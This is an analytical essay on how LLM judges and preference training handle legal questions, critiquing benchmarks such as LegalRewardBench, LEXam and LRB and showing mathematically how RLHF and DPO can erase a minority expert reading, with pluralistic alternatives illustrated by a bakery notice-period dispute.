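A judge that scores well on LegalRewardBench should also help improve a model's answers. To test this, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each question from two other Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval, and had ten judges each pick the best one. The average score was 51.0 without a judge and 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5, the highest of the ten. The judges ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

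The correlation looks more precise than the data allow. The researchers used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so an average gain of 3.3 points is equivalent to about three questions out of 100 going from no marks to full marks. Less than 0.3 points separated the top three judges, so one different answer could have changed their order. Using the worst judge gave slightly worse results than using no judge.

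The two tests also overlap, because the 182 pairs scored by fixed rules came from LawBench tasks. Picking from four finished answers does not test whether a language model in training could exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Why beating human agreement proves little

Claude Opus 4.7 matched the labels on 86.9% of pairs, while two annotators matched each other on 79.2%. These figures do not show that the model judges legal answers better than people do.

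One reason is the small sample. The researchers say they rechecked 5% of the pairs, or about 67, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The published percentages suggest a larger sample, since 99 out of 125 is exactly 79.2% and no whole number out of 67 gives that figure. Even with 125 pairs, the margin would be seven points. The figures for single levels must come from far fewer pairs.

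The two percentages also measure different things. The model's figure compares its verdicts with the labels, and the human figure compares one fallible person with another. Suppose that each annotator is right with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Leaving out ties, they agreed on 83.9% of pairs, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.839,\qquad p\approx 0.91$$

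On these assumptions, each annotator would be right 91% of the time, more often than Claude Opus 4.7. The true figure could be lower if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

The most serious problem is that Huang and colleagues removed every pair on which the student disagreed with the automatic scores. They report that human and automatic verdicts agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure describes the pairs before filtering, they started with about 1,665 pairs and removed about 330. The removed pairs probably included many of the hardest legal questions, as well as plain mistakes by Gemini or the students.

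Such a filter favours models. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 pairs are clear and 200 are contested, with competent lawyers evenly divided on each contested pair. If the student agrees with Gemini on all the clear pairs and 100 of the contested ones, 900 pairs remain, and the label on each is the answer Gemini preferred. Another model with the same preferences as Gemini would score 100%. A second competent lawyer would match the label on the 800 clear pairs and about 50 of the contested ones, or 94%. The lawyer is no worse a judge, but scores lower because the filter makes Gemini's preferences the correct answers on the contested pairs.

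The human verdicts were not fully independent of models either. For writing tasks, the annotators could read Gemini's reasons for its scores, and their agreement was by far the highest on those tasks. They were also allowed to use a language model to analyse a long question, but not the answers. All five annotators were students, so the benchmark does not compare any model with a practising lawyer, a professor or a judge.

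### Fifty answers to Swiss law exams

Fan and colleagues compared an LLM judge with more experienced people. Their benchmark, LEXam, contains 2,841 open questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, with the professors' solutions. The judge combined three models that are now outdated, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and used the lowest of their scores for each answer.

Three co-authors with master's degrees in Swiss law, each of whom had or was working towards a doctorate, scored 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10. A law professor supervised them. They worked independently, scoring each answer by how much of the professor's solution it matched. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.49.

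Fan and colleagues then left out one expert at a time and checked whether the LLM judge or the omitted expert came closer to the average of the other two. The judge came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons. The researchers conclude that the combined judge is a statistically justified replacement for experts on these questions.

This is better evidence than LegalRewardBench provides, because the experts scored every answer and the researchers did not remove the disputed ones. But the test is easier to do well on than it sounds, because an expert's score is often further from the average of two colleagues' scores than a cautious guess would be. When the researchers tested a program that gave every answer a constant score of 3 or 4 without reading it, the program won 50.7% of its comparisons with the experts. It did not pass the test, which also requires a statistically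 significant lead, and the LLM judge's 71% is clearly better.

The researchers tried twelve judges, both single models and combinations, on the same 50 answers before choosing one, so the chosen combination probably did somewhat better on these answers than it would on new ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B both failed the test on their own. GPT-4o passed, but its scores were on average 1.19 points higher than the experts'.

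Fan and colleagues found that the gap between models and experts was largest on answers where the experts disagreed with each other. They also found that LLM judges' scores matched the experts' less well on answers written by people. A developer comparing a model with human lawyers therefore cannot assume that the judge is equally reliable for both.

### Practising examiners and the minority view

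*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with official examiners. The researchers gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The official committee marked the models' written judgments, and GPT-4o marked them using criteria from the committee's documents. GPT-4o's marks often differed from the committee's, and the committee passed none of the judgments. However, the exam had only one written case, and GPT-4o was already an old model.

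*AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for drafting appeal judgments, had four legal experts review an LLM judge's evaluations of 50 cases. Kappa was 0.45 on the predicted outcome. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but by the usual convention it is moderate. On quality, the rank correlation with the experts ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the real verdict. In this study, the judge agreed with the experts most closely where it had an official result to compare with.

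The most informative study is from Thailand. In it, three practising lawyers, all certified bar examiners, wrote three exam questions with solutions. Law students, practitioners preparing for the bar exam and eight language models answered them. The three examiners and 26 LLM judges then each marked the same 15 answers, using the same questions, solutions and official marking rules. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

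On 12 of the 15 answers, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as three leading models did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 and 0.79, respectively). The other three answers concerned a company director's authority. The candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the good-faith exception it depended on, Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. The marking rules give 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing.

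Examiner A gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers and three averaged between 2.33 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with an average of 2.33, but no model consistently marked as A did. The three leading models had noticed the omission, since they mentioned the missing section in their explanations every time.

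Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as convergence on the majority's reading. Some of the models' scores are more accurately described as compromises. On the first disputed answer, the three leading models gave scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which correspond to "acceptable" reasoning, a category none of the examiners had chosen.

Such a compromise does very well on the test Fan and colleagues used. The next table shows their test applied to that answer, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and a score of 5.5.

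| Examiner left out | Examiner's score | Average of the other two | Examiner's distance from it | Claude's distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Claude comes closer to the panel's average than any of the three examiners, but with a score that none of them would give. That is a good result if the score is meant to estimate the average. But a student would conclude from it that the reasoning was acceptable, when one examiner thought it worthless and the other two thought it good.

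The Thai result depends on three answers to one question and a single dissenting examiner, A. Nobody knows how many Thai examiners share A's view, and the researchers chose not to have the examiners discuss the marking rules beforehand. The result still shows that agreement among many models is not the same as agreement among many independent experts, though a developer who saw 22 of 26 models award a middling or good mark might think the question settled.

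Pooling several models can still reduce their individual errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks, measured by weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best of the three. But pooling cannot supply a view that is missing from all the models' outputs.

### Position, length and a model's own answers

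Researchers have found several biases that affect LLM judges in any field. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists biases based on an answer's position, length and emotional tone, and a preference for the judge's own writing.

Position bias is the easiest to control. Huang and colleagues had the model judge each pair of answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. When the verdict changes with the order, discarding the pair or sending it to a lawyer is safer than picking one of the two verdicts.

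Length is harder to control because better legal answers are often longer. In LegalRewardBench, the preferred answers average 643 in length, compared with 482 for the rejected ones, and at the decision level they are almost twice as long. A judge could therefore match many labels by choosing the longer answer, even though the prompt forbids it. Reporting the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer would show how many labels length alone can match. Agreement with lawyers doesn't rule out the bias, because the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also tended to choose longer documents.

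Preference for a model's own answers is difficult to measure, because the judge's own answer may really be the better one, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Huang and colleagues tried to allow for this. For pairs that included one of the judge's own answers, they calculated

$$\text{self-bias}=P(\text{judge picks its own answer})-P(\text{label favours that answer})$$

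The result was negative for every model they list, and they conclude that the models did not systematically favour themselves.

This measure can miss favouritism when a model's answers are usually better than the alternatives. Suppose the label favours a model's own answer in 80 of 100 pairs. The model wrongly rejects its own answer in 10% of those 80 pairs and wrongly picks it in 25% of the other 20. It then picks its own answer 72 + 5 = 77 times, which gives a self-bias of −3 points. Yet its error rate is two and a half times as high when the label favours the other answer. Comparing the two error rates would reveal the favouritism.

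The evidence of bias in LEXam is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B favoured its own answers, scoring them 56.7 out of 100 when GPT-4o gave them 45.6. But Qwen3-32B also gave many weak models higher scores than GPT-4o did, including 13 points more for Llama 3.1 8B and 16 more for GPT-OSS-20B. The 11 extra points it gave its own answers may therefore only reflect a general leniency towards poor answers.

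Using a different model as the judge may not be enough, because judges can also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that this happens even when the judge works from a rubric, and that judges favour models that behave like them. It also describes using tasks with verifiable answers to separate bias from quality. In law, a developer could build pairs of answers in which only one cites an article that exists, and count how often the judge prefers the false citation when a model from its own family wrote it.

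### When an LLM judge is good enough

The evidence for LLM judges is strongest when the law is settled and a reliable reference answer exists. Once the judge has the reference answer, checking whether a response gives the surcharge on the welding fine as 3% a day takes little more than careful reading. An expert would look up the same figure, and anyone can show when the judge has made a mistake.

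However, reference answers can go out of date. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their exam solutions, which date from 2016 to 2023, may no longer be correct. An LLM judge that follows an outdated solution will reject the correct answer.

Humans still need to check an LLM judge's verdicts when the questions are narrow. In the LEGIT study, commercial models agreed less closely with Korean lawyers about individual issues than the two groups of lawyers agreed with each other. A developer can estimate the judge's error rate by having lawyers check a random sample of verdicts. The lawyers should choose the better answer before they see the LLM judge's choice or its reasons.

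Suppose an LLM judge labels 10,000 pairs and lawyers check 300 of them. At 15 minutes per pair and $125 an hour, the check takes 75 hours and costs about $9,400, compared with $312,500 for having lawyers label all the pairs. If the lawyers find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 4%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%.

However, the average can hide errors concentrated in one area of law. If the sample includes 15 pairs on consumer credit and all 12 errors are among them, the judge is wrong on 80% of the consumer credit pairs. A language model trained on its labels would learn that mistake thoroughly, because the labels would repeat it consistently. The developer should therefore look at errors by area of law and check more pairs wherever they cluster. The developer should also check some pairs on which several LLM judges agree, because models can make the same mistake.

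### When the argument becomes circular

On a contested question, a developer cannot validate an LLM judge just by showing that it agrees with the label. Someone chose that label from several defensible views, and the way they chose it may favour the judge.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain how this happens when developers select a judge model by its agreement with a panel of experts. If two examiners think an answer is good and one thinks it is unusable, a model that agrees with the third will have lower agreement with the panel, so the developer will choose another. The developer then reports that the chosen model agrees closely with experts, which is true only because the developer rejected the models that agreed with the dissenting examiner.

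LegalRewardBench removes disputed pairs, which has a similar effect. The remaining pairs cannot show how a model would judge the disputed ones, where an expert would be most useful.

Using models to judge models is more circular when no human checks the labels. According to Huang and colleagues, the labels in LRB, a benchmark by Franzone and colleagues (2026), come only from LLM judges. A model's score on such labels measures its agreement with other models. Lawyers would have to check a sample of the labels before anyone could interpret the score as a measure of legal quality.

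Training a model on one LLM judge's preferences and then measuring the improvement with the same judge is also risky, because the scores will almost certainly rise. If the judge scores long answers higher, the trained model will get higher scores by writing longer answers. A different LLM judge is a better test, but it may have the same preference.

To avoid this circularity, the developer needs verdicts that the LLM judge did not influence. Several lawyers could separately judge a random sample that includes the disputed pairs, without seeing any model's verdict. The developer should then compare the LLM judge with each lawyer as well as with the majority. If the lawyers split 60 to 40 on a type of question and the LLM judge always predicts the majority view, training on its verdicts would still remove the minority view.

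Even on those questions, an LLM judge can check whether each answer quotes the contract accurately, cites provisions that exist and discusses the clause in dispute. Lawyers can then spend their time deciding which interpretation is better supported, and record any disagreement.

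## What should a model do when the law is unsettled or the sources fall short?

Suppose the bakery's owner asks a legal model how much notice the mill owed her, and the model can read only her invoices. Nobody can answer without seeing the contract, because it might contain a notice clause. Now suppose the model has every relevant ruling and the contract, which has no notice clause. Of 100 contract lawyers who read the same material, 60 say six months and 40 say three. More research would not help, because the model and the lawyers already have everything relevant.

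If the model has only the invoices, it should ask for the contract instead of giving a figure. When it has the full file, it should tell the owner that there are two defensible readings and that one has more support, because abstaining would withhold useful information. If a developer labels both situations "uncertain", the model may learn to ask for documents that do not exist, or to describe a split among lawyers over a contract it has not read.

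### Pairs in which declining to answer wins

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces preference pairs for the problem of missing sources in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages and a language model answers from them. Its benchmark, LRB, uses 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a collection of 4,876.

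For each question, the researchers assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, with no passages on the same topic as the supporting passage. The researchers picked distractors at random, by keyword search or by a search for similar meaning. Four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, answered every question from every set, for a total of 2,400 answers.

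An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, recorded whether each answer attempted the question or abstained, then labelled the attempts for faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. Franzone and colleagues turned these labels into preference pairs by comparing the answers two at a time. If the supporting passage was present, an attempt beat an abstention. Between two attempts, the more faithful one won, with correctness and then completeness as tiebreakers. If the passage was missing, an abstention beat an attempt, and the other labels were ignored. The researchers discarded the remaining ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

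| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering beat declining, with the passage present | 610 |
| Declining beat answering, with the passage missing | 347 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Nearly four fifths of the pairs therefore concern only whether to answer. Legal correctness decides fewer than 5%.

The four models also declined to answer less often when the wrong passages were related to the question. They declined 95% of the time when random passages replaced the right one, but only 74% of the time when the replacements came from a keyword or similarity search. A legal model will mostly face the second, harder situation, because a search for rulings on notice will usually find something about notice.

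The ordered rule can favor the worse answer. When the supporting passage is present, a wrong answer beats an abstention, because correctness matters only if both answers attempt the question. About one attempt in five from those sets was unfaithful, wrong or incomplete, so LRB probably contains pairs that rank a bad answer above an abstention. When the passage is missing, a useful partial answer loses, because the judge is instructed to count any substantive answer as an attempt, even one with a warning. "If the contract has no notice clause, the mill probably owed you several months, so please send me the contract" would lose to "The context is insufficient", which tells the owner much less.

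### What four LLM judges agreed on

Experts had written the questions and reference answers, but LLM judges labelled all 2,400 answers, and no lawyer checked the labels. Franzone and colleagues had three more models label everything again and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two judges.

| Label | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
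| Attempted, abstained or unusable | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 0.722 |

The kappa for faithfulness is low partly because the labels are lopsided, with 86% of attempts counted as fully supported. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

The 91.7% is less reassuring than it looks because most of the pairs turn on whether to answer, and all but about two of those 957 pairs (99.8%) kept their winner. The other 99 or so changes must have come from the 263 pairs about faithfulness, correctness and completeness, the only ones that required any reading of the law. More than a third of those 263 lost their winner, mostly by becoming ties. The four judges agree almost perfectly that "The context is insufficient" is an abstention, but they agree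 much less on which of two real answers is better.

### How length changes the score

Franzone and colleagues used language models as reward models by measuring how probable a given answer is under each model. The usual score is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Each logarithm is negative, so every extra token lowers the score. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, an abstention of 12 tokens scores −8.3 and an answer of 104 tokens scores −72.1.

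Those are roughly the average lengths in LRB when the passage is missing. When it is present, winning answers average 94 tokens and losing answers 11. A model that favors short text would get most of the 347 abstention pairs right and most of the 610 answering pairs wrong, regardless of what the passages contain. For LRB, the researchers therefore divided the score by the number of tokens, which gives −0.69 for both answers in the example.

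DPO training still uses the sums, so the researchers also changed the data. They used Ministral-8B, a small model from 2024, to lengthen the shorter answers in the mismatched pairs. The table shows how often two small models picked the preferred answer after DPO on different data. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of answers based on supplied non-legal documents.

| Training data | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Ministral, 8 billion |
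|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General pairs | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| LRB | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General pairs and LRB | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| LRB, rewritten | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General pairs and LRB, rewritten | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The largest gain is 25.6 points, for Ministral in the last row. The original legal pairs added only 2.6 points, less than the general pairs.

Franzone and colleagues conclude that how the pairs are built matters more than how many there are. But they measured these scores on 280 pairs rewritten with the same prompts as the training data, so the trained models may partly have learned to recognise the rewriting.

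The rewriting also changed what many pairs teach. Where an abstention had lost to a real answer, Ministral replaced the abstention with a confident answer that drew on general knowledge and ignored the passages. These pairs now usefully teach a model to base its answers on the sources, but they no longer penalise it for declining when the passages contain the answer. Because the remaining abstentions are mostly on the winning side, a model trained on these pairs could learn to decline too often. The rewritten abstentions are better than the originals, though, because the prompt called for an explanation of what was missing and which sources would supply it.

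Franzone and colleagues tested only how models rank finished answers. They did not check whether the trained models themselves abstain at the right moments.

### From Victorian crime to American housing

The researchers also tested whether this training helps with the law of another country. Ministral's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on 500 yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes. On 117 questions from the American bar exam, it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

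Before training, Ministral answered "yes" to almost every housing question. It was right on all the questions whose answer was "yes" and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the others. Much of the gain came from no longer answering "yes" almost every time, and two Qwen models that received similar training improved by less than three points. Both tests supplied the right statute or case passage with every question, so the results don't show whether abstention carries over to another jurisdiction.

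LRB has no pairs about questions on which experts disagree either. It creates uncertainty by removing a passage, and each question keeps one reference answer. The prompt for judging correctness gives "It depends on the facts" as an example of an incorrect answer. That is fair where the reference answer states a clear condition, but a judge following it on a contested question would penalise an honest account of the disagreement.

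### How 60 to 40 becomes 58 to 1

When experts divide, ordinary preference training can hide the division even if every vote goes into the data. Take the 100 lawyers who considered the bakery's full file. Let A be the six-month reading, which 60 prefer, and B the three-month reading. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these votes exactly has a gap of

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.405$$

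As in the skateboard example, the best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the starting odds by e^(0.405/β). With β at 0.1, the value Franzone and colleagues used, the factor is about 58, so a model that began with equal odds would end up giving the six-month reading 98.3% of the time.

DPO leads to the same place without a reward model. Let z be β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changes the odds of A against B. The average loss over the 100 votes is

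$$-0.6\log\sigma(z)-0.4\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

This is smallest when σ(z) is 0.6, so z is again 0.405 and the odds again change by a factor of 58. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes β log(π/π_ref) as DPO's implicit reward, and a developer who has kept the starting model can use it to recover the lawyers' 60% split. The bakery's owner can't do this, because the owner sees only the text.

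The next table gives the results for different values of β. The last column is for a model that initially preferred the three-month reading by nine to one.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share for A, equal start | Share for A, start of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60.0% | 14.3% |
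| 2 | 1.22 | 55.1% | 12.0% |

Setting β to 1 reproduces the lawyers' split only if the model started out neutral between the two answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this point about the method in general in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and argue that a language model is almost never neutral. For the model in the last column, a β of about 0.16 would give 60%, but the next question would need a different value.

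The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the votes on this question exactly, that the votes depend only on which reading of the law an answer adopts and not on how it is written, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training usually falls short of all three assumptions. For example, a reward model also learns from similar questions, and developers stop training early. The figure of 58 to 1 is therefore a theoretical optimum, and nobody has measured it in a legal model.

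Small panels can make things worse. If three lawyers split two to one and the reward model fits their votes, the odds of the majority's answer are multiplied by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If the developer replaces the 100 votes with a single majority label, no finite gap between the two answers' rewards fits the data, so training widens the gap until something stops it. Xiao and colleagues show that if the developer removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is only 51%.

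Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, report a similar loss of variety in practice. They compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American respondents was 0.37 before alignment training and 0.53 after it. The distance also grew for nearly all the other models they tested. These models are old, the surveys were not about law, and the models were not trained only on preferences, so the result is consistent with the calculation but does not confirm it.

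### "Hard to say"

A model could warn users about divided legal opinion only if it could tell where opinion divides. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) provides some evidence on this. The study covers 110 recent US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with training in legal philosophy read all 220 opinions and answered 14 questions about each, including whether the opinion follows the text or the purpose behind it, and whether it treats constitutional meaning as fixed or evolving. Annotators could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say".

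This produced 9,240 labels. Two annotators chose the same label 69% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.474. They agreed least, at 51%, on whether an opinion favours treating everyone alike or correcting disadvantage.

Ten current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then answered the same questions. All ten chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had given different labels. For seven of the ten, the most common type of disagreement with an annotator was that the model answered "hard to say" when the annotator had picked a side.

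Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are uncertain about the same opinions as people. Part of this pattern follows from the design. There were only three options, so when three labels all differed, one had to be "hard to say", which means a person had already found the opinion unclear. The models' instructions also allowed "hard to say" both when an opinion contained no relevant evidence and when the evidence was balanced. A dissent about a filing deadline, for example, may contain no evidence about equality, and "hard to say" would then reflect that absence rather than disagreement among lawyers.

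There were also only three annotators, all junior: a graduate of an undergraduate law programme, a student on a professional law degree and a master's student. They classified other people's reasoning and did not say what the law was. A direct test would ask practising lawyers and models both settled and contested legal questions, with separate answer options for "the sources don't contain the answer" and "lawyers would disagree".

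### Reproducing the split

One remedy is to change the objective so that training keeps the vote distribution. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. For the bakery, the odds are then e^0.405, or 1.5 to 1, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

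The pure version sometimes produced nonsense, such as the word "thank" over and over, because nothing tied the model to normal language. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the tie to the starting model for text to which the starting model assigned a low probability. The mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT with 1.3 billion. Both models are obsolete, and the researchers did not test legal questions.

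Even if a model gave each answer exactly as often as lawyers chose it, this would be a strange way to give legal advice. Of 100 bakeries with the same contract, 60 would hear "six months" and 40 would hear "three months", and none would learn that lawyers disagree. Sorensen and colleagues call this approach distributional pluralism and recommend it for simulating a population, but they accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. For legal advice, it is more useful for the model to report how the lawyers' votes were split.

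### Rewarding an answer that gives both readings

Sorensen and colleagues use "Overton pluralism" to mean presenting every reasonable answer together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. A developer could train for it with ordinary preference pairs by adding a third answer, C, that recommends a course of action, explains both readings and identifies the better-supported one.

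Suppose 90 of the 100 lawyers prefer C to a confident answer of six months, and 90 also prefer it to a confident answer of three months. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training makes C 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely as either confident answer. The same sharpening that erased the minority reading does no harm here, because C includes that reading.

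It is uncertain whether lawyers or clients would vote that way. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers, which would work against C in a quick comparison. A rubric could counter this by giving points for each defensible reading and deducting points for calling an open question settled.

A model trained only on such pairs might also start to report disagreement where there is none. The data would also need pairs on settled questions, in which the hedged answer loses. For example, an answer that gives the 3% surcharge rate should beat one that reports disagreement among lawyers about it. The 610 LRB pairs in which answering beat declining guarded against needless abstention in the same way, before the rewriting changed most of them.

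Setting out both readings can also create false balance if 95 lawyers support one and five support the other. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer, but warn that models in 2024 did this poorly. To test current models, a developer with stored votes could take the questions where a model estimates 60% support for an answer and check whether about 60% of a new panel agree with it.

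Developers can produce such answers with one model or several. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible perspectives. It contrasts this with an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which one model summarises contributions from models for different communities. In law, the summary would need particular care, because merging three months and six into "about four and a half months" would produce a reading that none of the 100 lawyers holds.

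### Separate settings for separate methods

Some disagreements among lawyers have a known cause. Suppose the lawyers who say three months read the contract literally, while the others look to the purpose of a notice period. A developer could train a separate reward model on each group's votes, or give one model a setting for the method of interpretation. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among the ways to achieve it. Lawyers within each group may disagree little, which would leave little disagreement for training to erase.

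Zheng and colleagues tested something similar without any training. They gave the ten models the facts of each case and asked how a particular justice would answer the key legal question. Every case had a dissent, but without information about the justice, the predictions matched the majority opinion 90.9% of the time. Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly recalled the result. The researchers then added a profile of the justice's leanings on the 14 questions, drawn from earlier opinions, without naming the justice. Accuracy on dissents rose from 9.1% to 40.6%, while accuracy on majority opinions fell from 90.9% to 82.9%.

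Describing an interpretive method to a model can therefore move it away from the dominant answer, though on average the models still missed most dissents. The profile did not isolate legal method, because one of the 14 questions was about political conservatism and liberalism, but most of the improvement remained when the researchers left that question out.

A model can also depart from its setting without anyone noticing. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies how models adapt to the values of different organisations, found that in one domain models with similar accuracy differed widely in how closely they followed the intended decision process. A model set to read the law literally might likewise reach the right number by arguing from the law's purpose, so lawyers would have to check its reasons as well as its result.

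Settings suit a lawyer who knows how the judge in her case reads contracts, but they suit the bakery's owner less well because she has no reason to know which method a court would use. If she tries both settings, she may believe the answer that gives her six months.

### The client wants a recommendation

The bakery's owner might object that she asked for advice and got a survey of legal opinion. She has two weeks of flour left and has to decide what to do. An answer that only lists the readings would be a failure, even if it described the law perfectly.

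But a good recommendation depends on the division. Suppose she would recover $20,000 under the six-month reading and $8,000 under the three-month reading. A lawsuit would cost her $9,000 either way, and the mill offers $8,000 to settle. If the six-month reading has a 60% chance in court, suing is worth

$$0.6\times 20{,}000+0.4\times 8{,}000-9{,}000=\$6{,}200$$

on average, so she should take the offer. A model that had turned 60% into 98% would value the lawsuit at about $10,800 and tell her to sue.

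This calculation treats the share of lawyers who favour a reading as its chance in court, but lawyers may prefer a reading that local judges reject. A developer should check the shares against later rulings before a model uses them as odds. The owner may also be unable to risk $9,000, which makes the settlement more attractive than it looks from the averages alone.

The answer can still begin with the advice, "Take the $8,000 and start buying flour elsewhere today," and then give the reasons in two sentences. Most contract lawyers would expect six months' notice, but a large minority would say three, and if three is right, she would lose money by suing. An owner in a hurry can stop reading after the advice, while one willing to risk a lawsuit will know enough to reject it.

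Some advice is sound on either reading. She needs another supplier and should record what the change costs her, whether the mill owed her three months or six. A model can recommend such steps firmly without claiming that the law is clear. It can do this even if it has seen only the invoices, as long as it asks for the contract before giving her a figure.
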